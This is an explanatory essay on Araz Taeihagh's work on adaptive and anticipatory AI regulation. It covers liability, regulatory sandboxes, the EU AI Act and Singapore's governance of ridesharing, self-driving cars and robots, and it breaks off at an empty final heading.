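# Araz Taeihagh on adaptive and anticipatory AI regulation

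## Who Araz Taeihagh is and why he thinks ordinary regulation falls short

Araz Taeihagh is a public policy scholar at the National University of Singapore. He studies how governments regulate new technologies, from ridesharing and self-driving cars to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. He argues that governments should look for risks before harm occurs, learn from trials, and keep revising their rules as they get new information. Scholars call looking for risks early anticipatory governance (Taeihagh's own word is "proactive") and repeatedly revising the rules adaptive governance. He recommends this approach because he thinks the ordinary tools of regulation work badly on AI.

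Taeihagh came to policy from a technical background, according to his profile, *About Araz Taeihagh*, which also mentions the Oxford doctorate he defended in December 2011 on developing policies for "socio-technical systems". These are systems such as transport or energy in which machines and institutions depend on one another. Rankless' *Araz Taeihagh*, a citation listing, includes work from 2010 on policies for British transport emissions and from 2014 on a "virtual environment" for assembling policy packages. He moved to Singapore Management University in 2015 and to the National University of Singapore in 2018, and his research shifted to ridesharing, autonomous vehicles and care robots, then to AI in general and generative AI. *Big Tech doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, a National University of Singapore research feature from August 2026, gives his current post as Dean's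 Chair Associate Professor at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy.

### The diagnosis

The fullest statement of the diagnosis comes from Taeihagh (2021), in *Governance of artificial intelligence*, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Policy and Society*. Introductions of this kind review other people's work, and nearly every step of the diagnosis carries a citation to someone else. The selection and the conclusion are his. A second introduction from the same year, by Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett (2021), *Assessing the regulatory challenges of emerging disruptive technologies*, takes up the wider question of how governments should respond to technologies that are "still evolving with unclear trajectories". Neither piece sets out its case as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it like this:

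1. AI systems that learn from data behave in ways their makers cannot fully predict.
2. The companies that build these systems know far more about them than regulators do.
3. The technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it.
4. Regulations, taxes and subsidies work well only if the government has good information about its target and the target stays fairly stable.

The usual tools are therefore not enough for AI, and governments need policies that can change with the technology and new ways to get information.

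Machine-learning systems are unpredictable because they work out their own rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, so their decisions depend mainly on the data. Drawing on the literature, Taeihagh notes that such a system can encounter a "corner case", a situation its training did not cover. He cites fatal crashes of Tesla's partially autonomous cars, which misread conditions they had not encountered in testing. Simulation helps, but no designer can imagine every scenario. He also notes that the system may respond very differently to two almost identical inputs, so a tester who finds it safe in one situation cannot infer that it is safe in the next.

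The 2021 article covers only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. In *Governance of Generative AI*, Taeihagh (2025) extends the diagnosis to newer systems and adds hallucination, where a model makes things up, and jailbreaking, where a user manipulates a model into ignoring its safeguards. The premise is probably stronger for these newer systems. A car's software has one job, and its makers can at least list many of the ways it might go wrong, but nobody has a comparable list for a system that people use for homework, legal advice and writing code.

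Information asymmetry, where companies know more than regulators about how their systems work, is a separate problem. Companies could in principle disclose what they know, but no disclosure law can reveal what nobody knows. Taeihagh, following Guihot, Matthew and Suzor, writes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple have "huge informational and resource advantages". He adds that developers often keep their algorithms opaque on purpose, to prevent cyberattacks and protect trade secrets, and that intellectual property law protects this secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that developers' information about their products remains largely proprietary and that commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share their risk assessments.

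*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a work of economic theory, gives a reason to doubt that regulators can learn about a technology's dangers by asking the private labs developing it. Labs often disagree with regulators about how far a technology should go, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs about its dangers honestly. Taeihagh is also sceptical of laws that oblige companies to explain algorithmic decisions, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Even experts cannot trace how some systems produce outputs from their inputs, simpler designs that are easier to explain may be less accurate, and most people lack the technical knowledge to use the explanations.

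Another difficulty is the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and regulators meant to govern it. The 2021 article on AI describes this lag without using the phrase, which does appear in two other places. One is the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's brief on *Assessing the Regulatory Challenges of Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, which summarises the paper with Ramesh and Howlett. The other is Taeihagh's introduction to another special issue, *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies* (2023). Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, use ChatGPT as their example. Within months of its release in late 2022, people were using it in education, law and healthcare. Italy temporarily banned it over privacy concerns, and the EU sped up negotiations on its AI Act to deal with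 the large general-purpose models on which such products run.

Taeihagh's claim about these tools has become stronger. In 2021 he wrote that regulations, taxes and subsidies "may be insufficient", given the lack of information and constant change. By 2023 he described "command and control" (fixed requirements and prohibitions that the state sets and enforces) and incentive-based tools as "ill-equipped". He does not spell out the mechanism, but one follows from elementary economics. To write a safety standard, a regulator has to know which designs are safe. To tax a harm at the right rate, a finance ministry has to estimate the harm, and re-estimate it whenever the product changes. A carbon tax is feasible partly because a tonne of carbon dioxide stays the same from year to year, whereas AI has no such unit. Neither article examines a failed government tax or subsidy on AI, so his claim rests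 more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Commentators often call the situation Taeihagh has in mind "deep uncertainty". The term builds on a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as an insurer roughly does with house fires. Under uncertainty, the outcomes may be clear but the probabilities are not. A new kind of driverless bus could hit a cyclist, for example, but it hasn't driven enough miles for anyone to estimate how often it will. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot know or agree on the outcomes or their probabilities in advance. The long-run effect of chatbots on how children learn might be an example.

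When the probabilities are known, a government can calculate the best option. Under deep uncertainty, *Managing deep uncertainty* (2017) recommends that analysts stop trying to dictate the right choice and instead examine how well each option holds up across many possible futures.

Taeihagh rarely uses the term "deep uncertainty", and not as the name of his own thesis. The 2021 article on AI refers instead to a "high degree of uncertainty and complexity" and to problems that are "highly unpredictable, intractable and nonlinear". The term does appear in a conference paper by Nair and Taeihagh (2017), *Preparing for socio-technical transitions*, but there they are reporting a scheme by Walker and colleagues, which lists four ways of coping with deep uncertainty: plan for the worst case, aim for quick recovery, pick a policy that reduces harm across a range of conditions, or let the policy change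 as conditions change. Taeihagh's later work plainly favours the last of these, so the term is still a fair description of his view.

### Specific rules, vague rules and liability

If the premises hold, a specific rule for AI will soon be out of date, while a vague one will last longer but bind less. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) warns that prescriptive mandates risk "freezing early assumptions into law". Taeihagh focuses on vague rules and reports two reasons lawmakers write them. Some lawmakers write laws that are too general because they do not understand the technology well enough to be more specific. Others, he reports, citing Kroll and colleagues, deliberately avoid specific duties so that programmers remain free to experiment and improve their code. Programmers then also have room to evade responsibility for what the system does.

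Liability is an example of the dilemma. Suppose a self-driving car that has learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of images fails to recognise a man carrying a large mirror across the road, and kills him. Who should be liable for his death?

According to Taeihagh, existing law treats a machine as a tool under its human operator's control. But the passenger did not control the decision that killed the man. Suing the manufacturer looks more promising, since strict product liability requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The law distinguishes manufacturing defects from design defects. The car was built as intended, so it has no manufacturing defect. To show a design defect, the family may have to show that the risk was foreseeable, and the company will reply that no engineer wrote a rule about mirrors or could have anticipated what the system would learn. Taeihagh argues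 that many errors of learned systems fall into this gap because the makers neither control nor anticipate them.

A legislator might try to close the gap with a specific rule, such as a list of objects that every car must recognise. The list would omit mirrors, and a new generation of sensors might make it pointless. A vague duty to take "reasonable care" would still apply to the new sensors, but it would reopen the argument about what the company could have foreseen. Making companies pay for everything can discourage improvements to the technology, including those that make it safer.

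Taeihagh's own article mentions a way out of this case, though. Summarising Leiman's contribution to the special issue, he notes that the UK Parliament has passed legislation that puts responsibility for automated vehicles on insurers, and that Australia has some no-fault schemes. Under a no-fault scheme, the family gets paid without proving that anybody could have foreseen the accident. This fixed rule works even though the system is unpredictable, so unpredictability is a problem only for fixed rules that depend on someone's control or foresight. Information asymmetry is harder to solve, because insurers still need accident data to set premiums, and manufacturers hold much of it.

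### Does AI need special rules, and is the law slow by nature?

The insurance example points to an older objection to Taeihagh's diagnosis. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook argued against writing law for particular technologies. He compared the law of cyberspace to a "law of the horse". Many court cases involve horses, but the general law of sales, injuries and so on settles them, so a separate law of horses would add nothing. The same could be true of AI. Discrimination law still applies to a bank that uses a learned model to turn away customers because of their race. General law also has an advantage by Taeihagh's own standards, since a law that names no technology is slow to go out of date. The ChatGPT episode partly supports this objection too, because the Italian authorities acted within months using existing data protection law.

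Currie and colleagues answer that Easterbrook wrote when digital systems were rudimentary, and that AI needs its own rules because of its opacity, autonomy and systemic risks. They cite Taeihagh for the widening gap between technology and regulation. However, an argument's age does not refute it, and the liability case allows a better reply. Like the vague rule, general law works when a court can find a person who controlled the machine and could have foreseen the harm, but learning systems make such a person harder to find. Courts also usually act after the damage, on evidence that the claimant may have to get from the company. This reply works for accidents like the one with the mirror, but it is much weaker for privacy or discrimination, where liability often does not depend on foresight. Taeihagh himself leaves to future research the question of which distinctive features of AI warrant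 a different approach from earlier technologies, although much of the case for new forms of governance depends on the answer.

Other critics agree that the law is slow but deny that technology is the main reason. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (2022), a commentary on American policy, treats the pacing problem as only one cause of the breakdown of traditional lawmaking, along with a dysfunctional legislature and Congress's endless delegation of power to agencies and states. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) goes further, implying that governments are ignorant about AI partly because they have not monitored it. It argues that AI's policy challenges are "not inherently illegible", because the field routinely produces data and metrics that governments could use, and the technologies now affecting society had been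 in research and development for well over a decade.

Taeihagh can accept most of this. Watching a technology before it causes trouble is what he means by a proactive approach, so the disagreement is about whether the lag is inevitable and hardly about what to do. He also no longer attributes the lag to speed alone. In the 2026 feature from the National University of Singapore, he says that the AI race between the United States and China makes governments less willing to regulate their own technology firms, for fear of falling behind. This is a concession, because better information does much less for a government that has decided not to act than for a regulator who wants to act and cannot.

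A regulator who cannot predict a system, and who knows less about it than its maker does, is also badly placed to write a good rule for it in advance. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes legal responses to new technology as "panicked, preachy, and prone to overreach", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that acting on incomplete information may produce ineffective or even harmful interventions. Taeihagh's diagnosis alone therefore supports waiting about as well as it supports acting. It favours early action only if governments can find out that a rule is wrong, and change it, before the rule does much damage.

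## What he means by adaptive governance and which tools he recommends

Taeihagh wants to make rules easier to correct because early ones may be wrong. His 2021 article on AI describes adaptive governance as a shift from command and control towards more flexible approaches, in which governments repeatedly adjust and improve their regulations and policies as they gather new information. He cites Linkov and colleagues for this definition, along with two papers he co-wrote, one with Li, de Jong and Klinke and the other with Tan. He is cautious about the benefits, writing that adaptive approaches are "purported" to help governments spot risks in systems that change over time and hear about problems that are not yet on their agenda.

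Adaptive governance is appealing as a response to a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. While a technology is young, a government could steer it easily but does not know what effects it will have. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology and it is hard to steer. Adaptive governance is an attempt to act early while remaining able to revise those early decisions.

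Adaptive governance is easy to confuse with ideas that often accompany it, such as hybrid governance, which concerns who regulates. Taeihagh, drawing on Guihot and colleagues and on Hemphill, describes hybrid governance as a mixture of state and non-state bodies in which industry standards operate under "public regulatory oversight". For example, an industry body might write a safety standard for care robots while a ministry checks that manufacturers meet it. This arrangement is hybrid even if the standard goes unrevised for decades. A ministry can also be adaptive without industry's help, by regularly revising its own rules. Taeihagh says that both approaches diminish the government's role in controlling how society distributes its resources. This is plausible for hybrid governance, but it is hard to see why it must hold for adaptive governance, since a state can revise its rules often and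 keep firm control. His 2023 overview, *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies*, includes "government stewardship" among its main themes.

Light-touch regulation relies mainly on voluntary guidance and existing law. The term describes how binding the rules are. Such regulation is adaptive only if the government collects evidence and changes the guidance in response. Strict rules can be adaptive too. For example, a health ministry could ban chatbots from prescribing drugs and review the ban every year in light of new trials. Anticipatory governance concerns timing, and it isn't necessarily adaptive, because a government can look ahead very well and then write a rule that it never revisits.

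Waiting is harder to tell apart from adapting, because a government doing either may have no firm rule yet. A government is adapting if someone is collecting information and has the authority to act on it, as when a transport ministry requires every operator to send it crash data and will use that data to make a decision in 18 months. A ministry that is "monitoring developments" may just be waiting.

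### Five ways to respond to a risk

In his work on transport, Taeihagh classifies government responses to new technologies in more detail. Li, Taeihagh and de Jong (2018), in *The Governance of Risks in Ridesharing*, drew five strategies from a review of research on risk. Taeihagh and Lim (2018), in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, then applied them to self-driving cars.

| Strategy | What the government does | Example from self-driving cars |
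|---|---|---|
| No response | Takes no specific action, perhaps because it does not understand the risk | Setting no safety standards for road tests |
| Prevention-oriented | Tries to eliminate the risk, if necessary by banning the technology | Closing certain routes to test cars after a safety concern |
| Control-oriented | Accepts some risk and uses formal rules to keep it at an acceptable level | Requiring cars to pass a safety assessment before road tests |
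| Toleration-oriented | Prepares the system to cope under many different conditions | Requiring manufacturers to plan for a wide range of accidents |
| Adaptation-oriented | Improves the system's ability to learn and change, often together with the people affected | Asking interested parties to help choose between ways of regulating safety |

By 2021 Taeihagh's list had a sixth entry, "precaution-oriented".

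Li and colleagues think prevention suits highly predictable risks but is slow to respond and can paralyse a system. Control relies on traditional risk assessment, so it assumes that science can narrow the uncertainty. Taeihagh doubts this for AI. Toleration and adaptation are both meant for surprises. A government practises toleration when it prepares alternatives in advance, such as keeping several sources of energy in case one fails. For adaptation, Li and colleagues give the example of round-table talks about the risks of mobile phones. The talks had no fixed procedure and only a vague list of issues, and the chair let all participants voice their concerns.

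Taeihagh and Lim used the five strategies to compare eight countries and the European Union as of about 2018. They used laws, official documents and news reports to classify each government's response to safety, liability, privacy and cybersecurity risks, for a total of 36 classifications. Some form of control appears in 24 of them, "no response" in nine, and adaptation in only four: Australia on safety and privacy, and Britain and Singapore on cybersecurity.

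Most governments avoided strict safety measures because they wanted to attract the industry. The United States asked companies for a voluntary safety assessment. Britain published a code of practice with no legal force and let companies test on any public road without official approval. Taeihagh and Lim call this "light" control. Japan was much more careful, with a licensed driver in every test vehicle and police officers riding along to check that the vehicle worked properly.

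The comparison is a useful overview, but some of its classifications are questionable. The American entry for privacy is based on the SPY Car Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2017 and Congress never passed. Australia's entry for adaptation on safety is based on a request for feedback on four regulatory options, which falls short of changing a rule in response to evidence. The study classifies Germany as "no response" on cybersecurity, although Germany had set up working groups to study such issues. It records what governments did or announced but doesn't measure whether any of it reduced accidents, so it doesn't show whether adaptation works better than control.

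Taeihagh and Lim's strangest label is for Singapore, which in 2017 created a five-year regulatory sandbox for self-driving cars, a supervised trial under temporary rules. They classify Singapore's approach to safety as control, but by the definition in Taeihagh's 2021 article, a sandbox is a typical tool of adaptive governance. Both descriptions seem right, because companies had to meet binding safety requirements and the government could learn from the tests and legislate later. One policy can therefore combine control and adaptation, although the typology lists them as alternatives.

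### How each tool could change a rule

In the 2021 article, Taeihagh's examples of adaptive governance include sandboxes and other legal experiments, laws that require regular risk assessments, and guidelines that officials develop with the people affected. He discusses standards mostly in connection with self-regulation and hybrid governance. He says little about how a finding becomes a new rule, which is a serious gap because a tool that only produces reports does not make a government adaptive. He notes that the field still needs studies of how proposed frameworks can work in practice.

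Sandboxes let a regulator watch how a system behaves with real users before its general release. Taeihagh mentions that regulators can also use them to test new liability and accountability frameworks, which they then revise in phases. A ministry could, for instance, run a no-fault compensation fund for delivery robots in one district and count the claims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, considers sandboxes less useful where risks are low or the rules are already well established.

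A trial changes a rule only if someone is responsible for rewriting it afterwards. In 2004, for example, the central bank of the Philippines let two telecoms companies pilot mobile money, although it had no regulations for the service. It watched them closely and issued formal guidelines on electronic money five years later. The method worked, but five years would be a very long time in AI.

Periodic risk assessments can catch problems that a trial misses, because they continue after release. A company might have to report every year on the accidents its robots have caused and on changes to their software. But the company often assesses itself, and it knows far more about the product than the official who reads the report. Assessments probably work best when a permit expires unless the regulator accepts the assessment, because the company then has a reason to supply convincing evidence and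 the regulator has to make a decision.

Standards make results comparable. If every maker of care robots counts patients' falls the same way, a regulator can see that one robot causes three times as many as another. When a law refers to a standard, updating the standard can change what companies must do without another vote in parliament. Industry bodies write many of these standards, so their interests matter too. In its brief on Taeihagh's paper with Ramesh and Howlett, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy recommends "substantive" tools such as licences and standards for known risks, and "procedural" tools such as consultation for emerging ones. It calls this combination "hybrid", meaning a mixture of tools, not shared regulation by state and industry.

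Writing guidelines with the people affected can reveal problems that neither the company nor the ministry had thought of. For example, a carer may know that patients switch a robot off at night because its lights keep them awake. Such guidelines are soft law, meaning they create expectations that nobody can directly enforce. Taeihagh writes that their great advantage is speed, because governments and industry bodies can amend them faster than legislation.

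Governments can revise soft law quickly, but he acknowledges that compliance is voluntary, so nothing guarantees that companies will follow the principles, and there are often no uniform standards of enforcement. Agencies may also fail to coordinate. If the health ministry and the financial regulator publish different principles, a developer that sells the same system to hospitals and banks may face two incompatible sets of advice, neither of which fits well with the law. The study of self-driving cars includes examples of soft law that requires very little. British principles told manufacturers to manage personal data "properly" without defining the word, and Australia's transport commission recommended that companies avoid generating personal information "wherever possible".

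Taeihagh also reports proposals to write rules into a machine's software. A robot could, for example, blur faces automatically or delete recordings after a set time, and an update could change the rule in every robot at once. But many legal rules have exceptions that require judgement, and programmers cannot easily turn these into code. An opaque system also makes it easier to hide manipulation of the encoded rules.

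### The 2025 framework for generative AI

In 2025, Taeihagh proposed a framework for governing generative AI that emphasises "adaptive, participatory, and proactive approaches". *A framework for governance of Generative AI* (2025), a summary for public managers by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), links adaptive approaches to sandboxes and pilot programmes. These would let regulators find practical problems in a controlled setting and revise their rules step by step.

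Participation matters partly for legitimacy. Taeihagh counts limited public engagement among the problems of governing generative AI, and contributors to the special issue he introduces criticise "technocratic governance" and want a wider range of people involved. Participation is also practical, because teachers, patients and illustrators will notice some of a chatbot's harms before any ministry does.

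Being proactive means dealing with foreseeable risks before they cause harm. Among these risks, Taeihagh lists fraud, misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and difficulty controlling the systems. For example, a tax authority could try to jailbreak its own chatbot before releasing it to the public.

All this depends on what ANZSOG calls "capacity building within the public sector", a broad phrase that could cover a short seminar or a national laboratory. To learn from a trial, an agency needs at least some staff who can design a test and interpret the results, access to the company's records, and money to repeat the test when the product changes. It also needs an official with the legal power to change the rule.

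### An invented example

In an invented example, a city's housing office wants a chatbot to answer questions about rent subsidies. The office starts with a provisional rule that the chatbot must warn users that its answers are not binding. Before running a trial of 3,000 conversations, in which staff check every answer, it announces that the head of the office will revise the rule when the trial ends.

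The staff find 60 wrong answers, an error rate of 2%. Wrong answers appear in 11% of conversations with tenants whose income varies from month to month (33 of 300), but in only 1% of the others (27 of 2,700). Interviews with tenants show that most ignored the warning, and that some with irregular incomes did not apply for money they were entitled to.

The office therefore changes the rule. The chatbot must pass questions about irregular income to a human, and the office must compensate tenants who lose money because of a wrong answer. The supplier has to repeat the test whenever it updates the underlying model, since the trial covered only the old version. The office will review the rule again in six months.

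The chatbot would have met a fixed requirement of 95% accuracy despite the problem, because it was 98% accurate overall. A fixed rule could have set a minimum for each group of tenants, but the office would have needed to know which groups to list, and it learned this from the trial.

The trial could also miss rare but serious mistakes, such as the chatbot telling a tenant to stop paying rent, which could lead to eviction. If the true rate of such mistakes is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 conversations without the mistake rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly one in 1,000. If the chatbot handles 200,000 conversations a year, up to 200 tenants could still get this advice. Because small trials are much better at finding common problems than at excluding rare ones, a government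 may have to impose a strict rule against a rare but irreversible harm before it has any evidence from use.

### Is the EU AI Act the opposite of adaptive governance?

The EU AI Act is a binding statute that bans some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and backs these rules with fines. It also provides for experiments and revision, so Taeihagh's argument counts against it less than it first seems to. IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025), an overview by an association of privacy professionals, reports that the Act gave all member states until August 2026 to take part in a regulatory sandbox. Many had already set one up, and Spain had started the first pilot in 2022.

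The Act also sets out how lessons from trials can lead to changes in the rules, which Taeihagh's general account leaves vague. Article 57 requires national authorities to report every year on what they have learned from their sandboxes and, where relevant, on possible revisions of the Act. Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need to change. Article 7 lets the Commission add certain high-risk uses without new legislation, although a new ban still requires it. Binding law is therefore compatible with adaptive governance. A rule fails to be adaptive when nobody has to review it, which is true of many voluntary codes.

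Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, sees considerable difficulties for member states in building capacity, coordinating their work and making sandboxes attractive to AI providers. Companies have little reason to volunteer to show a regulator their products' faults. As an incentive, Article 57 exempts participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though they remain liable for damage to others. Regulators will still learn least about careless companies if only careful ones join.

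Regulators can also revise rules without testing them first. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, many of which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The proposal responded to new information, so it meets Taeihagh's definition of adaptation. But no company had yet had to comply, so the Commission had no evidence of how well the requirements protected people. The proposal was also unwelcome to any company that had already paid to prepare for the original date. Rules that are easy to improve are usually also easy to weaken or delay, and Taeihagh's definition includes no standard for how much evidence a government should need before relaxing a rule.

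## The role of the state: what he draws from Singapore

Most of Taeihagh's evidence about how governments revise their rules comes from Singapore, where he works. He and his co-authors have studied how the country has handled ridesharing, self-driving cars, drones and robots, and how its AI sector has grown. Singapore is an unusual place to test a theory of regulation because it is a city-state of about six million people, with a well-funded civil service and a party that has governed since 1959.

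### Ridesharing

Li and colleagues studied the regulation of Uber and its regional rival Grab from January 2013 to January 2018. They used news reports, parliamentary debates and documents from the Land Transport Authority, the agency in charge of roads and taxis. Li also interviewed seven people for about an hour each: two officials, three researchers, a newspaper correspondent, and a taxi driver who wrote on social media.

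For almost two years the government left the companies alone, because it saw them as technology firms that helped people find a ride at rush hour. Then taxi drivers complained that their new competitors did not have to follow the same rules. A 2015 law required booking services with more than 20 taxis to register and to send the authority live booking data. In 2017 the government introduced a licence for private-hire drivers, which required a background check, a medical examination and a ten-hour course. It also shortened taxi drivers' training and dropped a requirement that a certain percentage of taxis cover at least 250 km a day.

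Li and colleagues find all five of their strategies in this history, from no response to adaptation, and conclude that adaptation is better than the others. The case shows a government revising its rules in both directions. But a study of one country cannot establish that ranking, and the claim that the government received the taxi drivers' complaints well comes from the two officials.

The officials also said privacy was not a serious concern for citizens, because a 2012 law already protected their data. In late 2017 the public learned that hackers had obtained the details of 57 million Uber accounts the year before, 380,000 of them in Singapore. In July 2017 the government had proposed a duty to report such breaches, but the duty took effect only in February 2021.

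Li and colleagues credit Singapore's "policy capacity", its ability to marshal resources and make intelligent decisions, with getting companies to change course under pressure. One of their examples is Uber's response in August 2017, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had knowingly rented out more than 1,000 defective Hondas. Within two weeks Uber had fixed all 1,220 of them. The authority said it had been monitoring the recall, but one of the cars had already caught fire in January, and the public learned of the matter only from the newspaper. Live booking data would not have revealed a faulty part, so even an adaptive regulator has to request the data that would reveal such problems.

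### Self-driving cars

The government regulated self-driving cars much earlier in their development. According to a Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy article on Taeihagh's work (2025), Singapore's regulators only watched foreign developments in the early 2010s. By September 2016, the company nuTonomy was offering free rides in two driverless cars in partnership with Grab. The authority had marked out test routes in a business park.

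Traffic law hindered larger trials because it held a human driver responsible for the vehicle. In February 2017 Parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to recognise that the automated system might be in control. The amendment exempted the system, its operator and others involved in a trial from the provisions on driver responsibility. It came with a five-year regulatory sandbox, so the government could postpone permanent legislation until it knew more.

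Under the exemption, a car had to pass a safety assessment and the company needed a plan for dealing with accidents before any road test. The government could limit when and where the cars drove, set standards for their equipment and require companies to share data from the trials. Taeihagh and Lim explain that a human driver had to be present by default, but the authority could waive this requirement once the car had shown enough competence, and could then allow it onto more difficult roads. In October 2019 the authority extended the testing area to all of western Singapore, about 1,000 km of public road.

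Under this scheme, the company had to provide the evidence for relaxing a rule. A company that couldn't show its car was competent had to keep a driver in it and stay on the easy roads. The permit also gave the company a reason to hand over data it might otherwise have kept secret. In a 2023 study of data sharing, Tan, Taeihagh and Pande identified six kinds of barrier (technical, motivational, economic, political, legal and ethical) and recommended sharing data inside sandboxes.

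Tan and Taeihagh's 2021 case study of this policy says it uses two contrasting approaches at the same time, "prescriptive and experimentalist". The safety assessment is an example of the first, and the gradual move to harder roads is an example of the second. They conclude that strong political will and high policy capacity can bring a disruptive technology into use quickly, provided the country also has policies that encourage trials, cooperation between agencies and a business environment open to innovation.

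It is less clear what the government learned. Singapore set up a testing centre, CETRAN, and published a voluntary standard for self-driving cars, Technical Reference 68. The Lee Kuan Yew School presents this as a pattern in which trials produce lessons that become standards, but it doesn't name a trial result that changed a rule. The wider testing area shows that the authority became more confident, which is weaker evidence of learning than a new rule about cyclists after a near miss would be.

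### Drones, robots and the AI sector

Pande and Taeihagh (2023), in *Navigating the governance challenges of disruptive technologies*, asked whether Singapore's provisional rules dealt with the problems that autonomous systems cause. They examined the operational, legal, economic, social and ethical challenges of self-driving cars, drones, industrial robots and personal care robots. A single rule for all four would be hard to write. Even the same robot can pose different risks in different places, since a wheeled machine that is harmless in a warehouse could knock over a patient in a nursing home.

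In Singapore, Pande and Taeihagh found mandatory human supervision, rules on who is responsible for controlling a machine, mechanisms for stopping it, and standards for collecting and protecting data. For care robots, designers, manufacturers and operators helped to write provisional standards that list foreseeable hazards and allow for the various ways people will use the robots. Pande and Taeihagh conclude that Singapore has addressed most of the challenges and that its "control-oriented strategy" has limited the risks while making the country a test-bed. However, matching rules to challenges shows only that a rule exists for a problem, not whether, for example, a rule about falls prevents them.

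They also want clearer liability rules and more frequent revision of regulations. They suggest experimental regulations and sunset clauses, which make a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it. So Taeihagh thinks the government should adapt faster even in Singapore, his main example.

In *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore*, Ferenczy (2025) summarises a 2024 history by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh. The history runs from the National Computerisation Plan of 1980 through a 1992 plan for an "Intelligent Island" and the Smart Nation programme of 2014 to the national AI strategies of 2019 and 2023. The government had thus been planning for computers for nearly four decades before it wrote an AI strategy. Khanal and colleagues attribute Singapore's rise in AI to central strategic control combined with separate experiments in individual sectors.

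### Control and stewardship

In 2021, Taeihagh claimed that adaptive governance reduces the government's control over how society distributes its resources. That is hard to reconcile with his work from 2023, in which he calls for government stewardship and, with Pande, praises a control-oriented strategy.

Some of the conflict comes from two meanings of "control". The 2021 claim is about who decides where money and effort go, while the 2023 study is about who decides what risks a machine may impose on the public. A government can leave the first decision largely to companies and keep the second for itself. In the trials of self-driving cars, for example, private companies chose to develop the cars, and the authority decided where the cars could drive.

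But Singapore also directs resources. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, report budget commitments of S$1 billion over five years for AI and another S$150 million to help businesses get computing power. This spending, and the government's planning of the sector since 1980, show that it has not accepted a smaller role. Taeihagh's own case studies therefore count against the 2021 claim.

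Another tension is that control-oriented strategies rely on the kind of risk assessment that Taeihagh distrusts for AI. The measures he and Pande found in Singapore mostly avoid this problem. A stop button works even if no one foresaw why it would be needed, and a human supervisor can respond to situations that no designer imagined. Like no-fault accident insurance, these fixed requirements work even when the risks are poorly understood, and a government can impose them on the first day of a trial and revise everything else later.

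They work only if a supervisor notices the problem in time, which is difficult after hours of watching a machine run without errors. Stopping must also be safer than continuing, which it may not be when a care robot is halfway through lifting a patient.

So control and adaptation are compatible if the state firmly controls permission to operate and stays flexible about the conditions. Taeihagh never puts it quite like this, and his labels obscure it. He and Lim classed the safety policy that includes the self-driving sandbox as control, but the sandbox counts as a sign of toleration in the ridesharing study from the same year.

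Stewardship is broader than control. In *Addressing Policy Challenges of Disruptive Technologies*, Taeihagh writes that governments should go beyond regulation and law enforcement to raise awareness, build partnerships and encourage responsible innovation. He presents this as a theme of the articles he is introducing, which describe quite different kinds of steward. Weiss and Biermann compare how France and Britain protect critical infrastructure, such as energy and banking, from cyberattacks. The French agency has about 600 staff, reports to the prime minister's office and can oblige private operators to strengthen their security, while Britain relies more on guidance and financial incentives. Porter and Tan, writing on Estonia after the 2007 cyberattack, see the government as an organiser that is neither a "policy monopolist" nor a "bystander". Because "stewardship" describes all three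 countries, the term alone gives a minister little guidance on how much compulsion to use.

### Can other governments copy Singapore?

Li and colleagues warn that other countries may not be able to copy the model. Singapore has made innovation a national strategy, and officials told them that, as a city-state, it has a tradition of proactive government. Its small size also makes it relatively easy for the government to find out what citizens want. They say much will depend elsewhere on factors such as the strength of the taxi associations and the state of the transport system.

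The Lee Kuan Yew School's article is less cautious and offers "important lessons for Asia's other fast-growing cities". But unlike most cities, Singapore is also a state, so its government could change the national traffic law, choose the test roads and license the drivers. The mayor of Jakarta or Mumbai would need the national government's help to change the law, and perhaps to do the rest. Political will is also easier to sustain when the same party has governed for over six decades, since a five-year trial is unlikely to outlast its sponsors.

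Public trust may be equally hard to reproduce in other countries. In a 2024 study of Singaporeans' willingness to use autonomous systems, Pande and Taeihagh found that people who trusted the government to regulate these systems were more willing to use them. Where people trust their government less, they might see a well-publicised trial as an experiment on the public.

In GovInsider's *Singapore solved the AI governance paralysis. Here's how*, a former minister of state in the Maldives argues that smaller governments might have an advantage. This is plausible for coordination, because a few officials who know one another can agree on a rule quickly. But a small government has fewer people who can test an AI system, and Singapore has a large budget to make up for its size.

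Other governments can copy a registration rule, a performance-based permit or a sunset clause from Singapore's laws, but they have to build the agency that uses them. Hungary's experience shows what can go wrong. Ferenczy compared 22 goals of Hungary's 2020 AI strategy with Singapore's plans, using public documents and interviews with two people involved in Hungarian AI policy. He found public financial data for only half of the goals. Ministry reorganisations had fragmented the work, and the reviews due every two years were missing.

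### What the trials miss

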